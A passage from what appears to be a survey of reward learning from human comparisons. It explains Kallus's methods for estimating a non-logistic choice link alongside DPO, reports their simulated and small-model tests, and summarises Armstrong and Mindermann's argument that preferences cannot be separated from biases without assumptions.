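Suppose people prefer response A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 80% of the time. Softmax can't fit all three, because the first two imply 84% for the third. If the link from reward gaps to choice probabilities is left free, the first two gaps must be equal. Setting each to 1 makes the gap between A and C 2, so the link passes through 70% at 1 and 80% at 2. As in Luce's argument for the exponential, this relies on the gaps adding up, so it needs at least three responses. The scale of the rewards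 remains unknown, but the developer doesn't need it after deciding how far the trained model may move from its original behaviour.

For each candidate set of rewards, one of Kallus's methods sorts the comparisons by reward gap and finds the non-decreasing curve that fits them best. It then keeps the candidate with the best fit. A second method estimates the curve by smoothing, and a third compares pairs of responses with other pairs. All three train the language model directly, as DPO does.

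Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices, moving the link away from the logistic curve in steps. At the most extreme setting, people choose the better response 51% of the time when the gap between responses is 0.5, 56% when it is 1 and 94% when it is 2, so they barely notice small differences and rarely miss large ones. All the methods did well with a logistic link. DPO's results got worse as the link moved away from it, while the smoothing method stayed best throughout.

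The pattern was similar in a test with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, but the smoothing method was less stable and the third method was the most reliable. That experiment had only four runs, and a reward model simulated the raters, so it doesn't show how far real raters depart from the logistic curve.

These methods correct only the shape of the noise. They assume that the shocks don't depend on which responses people compare, so they don't remove a bias or disagreement that affects some responses more than others. They also can't fit comparisons that form a cycle, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because no single reward score can. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that pooling raters who disagree can produce such cycles.

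Kallus also considers a weaker assumption, that the noise may differ from pair to pair as long as its median is zero. The better response then wins more than half the time by definition, and the car counts as better in all three rows of the commuter's table. But the choices show only which response is better, not by how much. Many different reward functions fit them equally well, and training on those functions can produce different models.

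### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

Every method so far assumes something about how people turn preferences into choices. *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines what an observer could learn without such an assumption. It splits an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns rewards into actions. The observer sees only the actions.

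Suppose the commuter takes the bus every day. She may like the bus and choose well, hate it and always pick what she likes least, or not care at all and follow a fixed rule to take the bus. All three explanations predict the same behaviour. The same problem arises however complicated her behaviour is, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly what she does. Watching her for longer therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. Asking her doesn't either without a further assumption, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour.

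Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose between these explanations by taking the simplest, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well. Anyone with a program that predicts the commuter's behaviour can turn it into any of the three explanations with a few extra lines of code, so all three are almost as simple as an explanation could be. A realistic account, with her actual values and a list of her biases, contains information that can't be determined from her behaviour, and is probably longer. Choosing the simplest explanation would therefore tend to rule it out.

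The argument doesn't make reward inference hopeless, since few people would believe that a commuter always does what she hates. But they reject that idea because of what they already believe about people, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The choice of assumption affects what can be inferred.

The Boltzmann rule with a positive β excludes both the commuter who picks what she likes least and the one with no preferences, who could not take the bus every day. It identifies utilities up to a constant and a scale, but an observer who relies on it alone will mistake every bias for a preference. An observer who also assumes, based on psychological research, that a certain bias is present can correct for it. An observer who treats people's considered corrections as better evidence than their first answers, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment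 with gambles, can use inconsistent choices to tell which of them were mistakes.

Another approach is to learn the bias where the goal is obvious. If the commuter is late for a hospital appointment and still drives, although the search for parking makes the car slower, the observer can infer that she ignores parking and apply this to ordinary days. This works only if she makes the same mistake in both situations. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Shah and others to learn people's biases from data with a neural network. It improved very little on the Boltzmann rule, which Shah's team attributed to the network planning less reliably than an exact calculation.
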